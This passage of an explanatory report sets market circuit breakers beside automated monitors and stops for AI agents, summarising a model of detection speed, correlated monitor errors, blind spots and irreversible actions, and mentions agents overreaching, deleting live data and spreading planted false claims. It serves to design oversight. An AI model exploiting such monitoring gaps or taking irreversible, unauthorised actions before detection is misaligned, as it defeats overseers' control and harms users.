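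The US halts of March 2020 also provide evidence against the effect. The MWCB Working Group points out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07%, close to the 7% threshold, and went no further. On all four days with a halt, it later fell beyond 7% but never reached 13%, although it fell 12.18% on 16 March. The group concluded that neither the 7% nor the 13% threshold had attracted prices. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would end trading for the day, because no fall had come near it.

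The exchanges' trade body, WFE, studied trades and quotes from the same days and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. On average, selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Both groups represent exchanges or their large customers, which have an interest in defending the system.

Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* gives a less favourable summary of earlier research, in which academics generally considered circuit breakers prudent but found little evidence that they reduced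 volatility after trading resumed.

These results may differ because the circuit breakers had different designs. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt was enough to close the market until the next day. In the US in October 1997, less than three points separated the first halt from the close of trading, and prices also kept falling after the first halt. In March 2020, the second threshold was six points beyond the first, and reaching it would have halted trading for only another 15 minutes. A magnet effect is more plausible when the second threshold is close and the halt it triggers is long, but three episodes with different economic news can't establish this as a rule.

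### How often a monitor must look

The market evidence is about particular stops. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out more generally when a monitor can keep an AI agent within its limits. Both are economists or analysts at the US Federal Reserve, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

In their model, an agent's risk, such as how much a trading agent has borrowed, normally fluctuates around a safe level. If the agent starts to misbehave, perhaps because of corrupted data, its risk drifts towards a limit. Monitors take noisy readings at regular intervals, and a controller stops the drift once the readings provide enough evidence. The average time to detect misbehaviour is

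Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D),

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D measures how much each reading reveals.

Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose drift takes 20 seconds to reach its limit. With α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, the monitor needs about 35 readings on average to detect the drift. If it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, detection takes 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, so the controller normally acts in time. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take about 17 minutes. The formula implies that the monitor must take a reading at least every 0.57 seconds.

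They call this requirement a Nyquist condition, after the sampling rule that prevents aliasing, although the danger here is responding too late rather than misreading a swing. More informative readings also help. Doubling D in the example cuts detection time almost in half.

The sampling condition is one of several orderings of time that the model requires.

| Required order | What happens otherwise |
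|---|---|
| Readings come much faster than detection takes | One reading is enough to detect the fault, which is harmless |
| Detection takes much less time than the misbehaviour lasts | Short bursts do their damage and end unnoticed |
| Detection and reaction together take less time than the drift needs to reach the limit | The stop comes too late |
| The drift reaches the limit long before an irreversible act is likely | Irreversible acts become the main danger |

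The formula for the agent's escape leaves out the agent's natural return to its safe level, so it is valid only if the drift is also fast compared with that return.

### Monitors that share errors

Adding monitors speeds up detection much less if they make the same errors, just as a large panel of similar AI judges is worth only a few independent ones. The shared errors set a minimum detection time. If one monitor needs 3.5 seconds to detect a fault, an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would still need about 1.8 seconds.

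Monitors make correlated errors when they run on the same model, read the same log or use the same market data. Nagaraj and Lee compare this limit on detection to the risk that many agents built on one model will fail together. In both cases, adding more monitors or agents doesn't remove the errors that come from what they share.

A floor only slows detection, but detection becomes impossible when a fault leaves no trace in anything the monitors measure. If the monitors count a coding agent's deletions but don't record which files it deletes, removing temporary files looks the same as making that many deletions in a live database. Adding a monitor that records the affected files would help, but adding another deletion counter wouldn't.

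If ten monitors each take a reading every ten seconds, taking them all at once leaves ten seconds between readings. Spacing them evenly cuts the gap to one second, but it doesn't remove an error that all ten monitors always share.

### Irreversible actions

Some actions leave no time for a response. In the model, irreversible acts, such as sending a payment, occur at random with an average rate of Λ. The chance of at least one during a period T is

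1 − e^(−ΛT),

whatever the monitors do. If such an act happens once in 1,000 days on average, the chance over 100 days is 9.5%. Better sensors, more monitors or a faster stop don't change this figure. Only lowering Λ before the agent starts, by removing its ability to take some of these actions, can reduce it. Halving Λ lowers the chance to 4.9%.

This result follows almost directly from one assumption. Nagaraj and Lee assume that an irreversible act takes no time, and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Nothing the controller does while the agent is running can change that rate or end the misbehaviour itself. They acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption.

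An automatic stop can prevent most irreversible harm if warning signs usually come first, but it can't help when the harmful act is the first sign of trouble. Suppose an agent misbehaves for ten minutes and has a 0.1% chance each second of doing something irreversible. The chance of permanent harm is 45%. If a monitor detects the misbehaviour and shuts the agent down after 3.5 seconds, the chance falls to 0.35%.

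The result also stops holding if there is a delay between starting an action and making it final. If a bank holds every transfer for ten minutes, a monitor that needs a few seconds can cancel a bad one. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but classify settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention because these change the actions available to the agent. Their argument therefore supports either banning an irreversible action or putting a delay or a check before it.

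The paper describes its simple model of risk as a deliberate caricature. The model's numbers are illustrative, and the simulations test the mathematics, not the behaviour of real agents. Using the model to calculate a safe sampling rate for a real agent therefore requires first measuring how fast that agent's faults develop and how much each reading reveals.

### The costs of stopping

Reducing false alarms slows detection, though only modestly in this model. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the detection time in the trading example, from 3.5 to 7 seconds. That is still fast enough to catch a fault that takes 20 seconds to reach its limit, but not one that takes five.

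A stop can also leave an action half finished. After the four halts of March 2020, exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had come in too late. A trader who had bought shares to offset one of those options would have been left with only the shares. Similarly, if a stop interrupts an AI agent after it has converted half of a database to a new format, the software may not work with either half. Engineers can avoid this by grouping steps so that either all or none take effect, or by letting the agent continue to the next safe stopping point. But waiting for a safe point adds to the intervention delay.

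Linked systems may not stop at the same time. In March 2020, US exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities automatically, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the minute or so this took. On three of the four days when trading halted that month, the main futures contract had also reached its own 5% overnight limit before the stock market opened, so traders could not use its price to judge how much further shares might fall. The CME later raised that limit to 7% to match the stock market's first threshold. After a halt, it now also reopens futures five minutes before shares so that traders have a price to guide them.

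An automatic stop is a decision loop too, so it can receive bad data, act late or fail. Designers can protect it against faulty monitors by using the median of the monitors' readings instead of the average. The median tolerates faults in just under half of the monitors, whereas a single extreme reading can distort the average without limit. But in Nagaraj and Lee's model, detection takes up to 57% longer with the median when all the monitors are working properly, because the median uses their readings less efficiently.

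### Caps on AI agents

In their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee propose caps for three kinds of agent. A trading agent would have a hard limit at the gateway that sends its orders, a coding agent would have no credentials for live systems, and a customer-service agent could not issue payments. These are design examples based on common engineering practice, and Nagaraj and Lee don't measure how much harm the caps prevent.

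The default limits in agent products, such as one level of subagents in Codex or eight running at once in OpenClaw, reflect what developers consider reasonable, but they are not evidence that the limits are set correctly. The test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with seven agents than with nine suggests that capping fan-out can sometimes improve results, but it measured task success rather than harm.

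The evidence is stronger for checks that can block an action. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code caught 83% of overreaching actions. If a check stopped the same share of irreversible mistakes, the 9.5% chance in the earlier example would fall to 1.7%. The power to block is essential, since the filter that kept planted false claims from spreading through teams of agents was almost useless when it could only detect them.

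Limiting connections between agents could lower the branching ratio. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a fleet where every agent affects all the others equally, dividing the fleet into isolated groups of equal size divides the branching ratio by the number of groups. If each failure causes an average of 1.5 others, a cascade can grow without limit. Splitting the fleet in two lowers the ratio to 0.75, and cascades then average four failures. But the groups can no longer share useful work, and a fault in a model they all use can still affect every group.

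A cap also has to fit the work. In Claude Code, a cap of 100 actions per instruction would not affect most work but would interrupt some of the longest tasks. Asking a person for permission to continue would avoid abandoning sound work, but the program would again have to wait for a person. The cap must also use current figures. Amazon's budget limit relies on delayed billing data, whereas a counter in the program that makes the calls can block the next call immediately.
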